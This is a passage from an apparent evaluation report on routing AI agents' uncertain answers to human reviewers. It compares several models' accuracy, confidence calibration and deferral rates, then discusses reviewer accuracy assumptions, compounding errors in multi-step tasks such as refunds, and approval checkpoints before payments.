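| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 0.645 | 41.6% | 89.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | did not qualify |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews because its stated confidence was worse at separating wrong answers from correct ones. GLM-5.2 and its reviewers had an estimated success rate of 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower bound of that estimate was 72.5%. Gemini-3.1-Pro used so few distinct confidence percentages that the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

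These results assume that reviewers correctly decide 90% of the cases they receive, but no clinician reviewed a deferred case for the study. If clinicians were right on 80% of them, Sonnet 5 would still qualify, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Luna would not. In some tests, such as the one with the Serengeti photographs, people do much worse on deferred cases than on ordinary ones, so an organisation should measure its reviewers' accuracy before relying on such a result.

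The target was also modest, since Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 almost reached it without human review. At a target of 85%, every agent needed a person to review more than 90% of cases. This is partly because the method aims five points above the target when it sets the threshold. For a target of 85%, it aims for 90%, the same accuracy it assumes for reviewers.

A deferred medical report can also guide the clinician. Each agent's report cites the patient records and medical rules behind its verdict, so a clinician could start with the relevant blood tests instead of searching the whole record. The Serengeti results suggest showing the clinician this evidence before the agent's verdict. But the citations could mislead the clinician if the agent overlooked the decisive test, so a hospital should compare clinicians' accuracy with and without them.

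### Tasks with many steps

A single score for the final result works poorly when an agent takes actions before producing that result. An agent that handles a refund may look up an order, write to the customer and transfer money. If the final score is low, a reviewer can correct the agent's report but may not be able to recover the money.

Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole task right is only 67%. To raise that to 95%, each step can fail at most about once in 390 attempts. By the calculation used earlier for a 1% limit, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is this low would take about 1,170 accepted steps without an error. An agent that detects and corrects its mistakes can succeed more often than these figures suggest.

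Separate scores for each step don't combine simply either. GLiDE, for example, returns a probability for each question it receives. If two answers each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that both are right can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how their errors are related. It is 81% when the errors are independent. A misread customer name at the first step can make every later step wrong while each later score stays high.

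In a more suitable design, the agent requests approval before particular actions, such as a payment above a set amount, and continues after the reviewer answers. This is harder to test than review at the end, where researchers can save each run once and try any number of thresholds on it. A reviewer who intervenes midway changes the agent's later steps, so, as Chatrath and colleagues point out, each policy needs its own runs or a realistic simulation. Testing their 16 agents on 750 cases took 12,000 runs, so comparing ten such policies would take 120,000, many of them with a person or a simulated reviewer.
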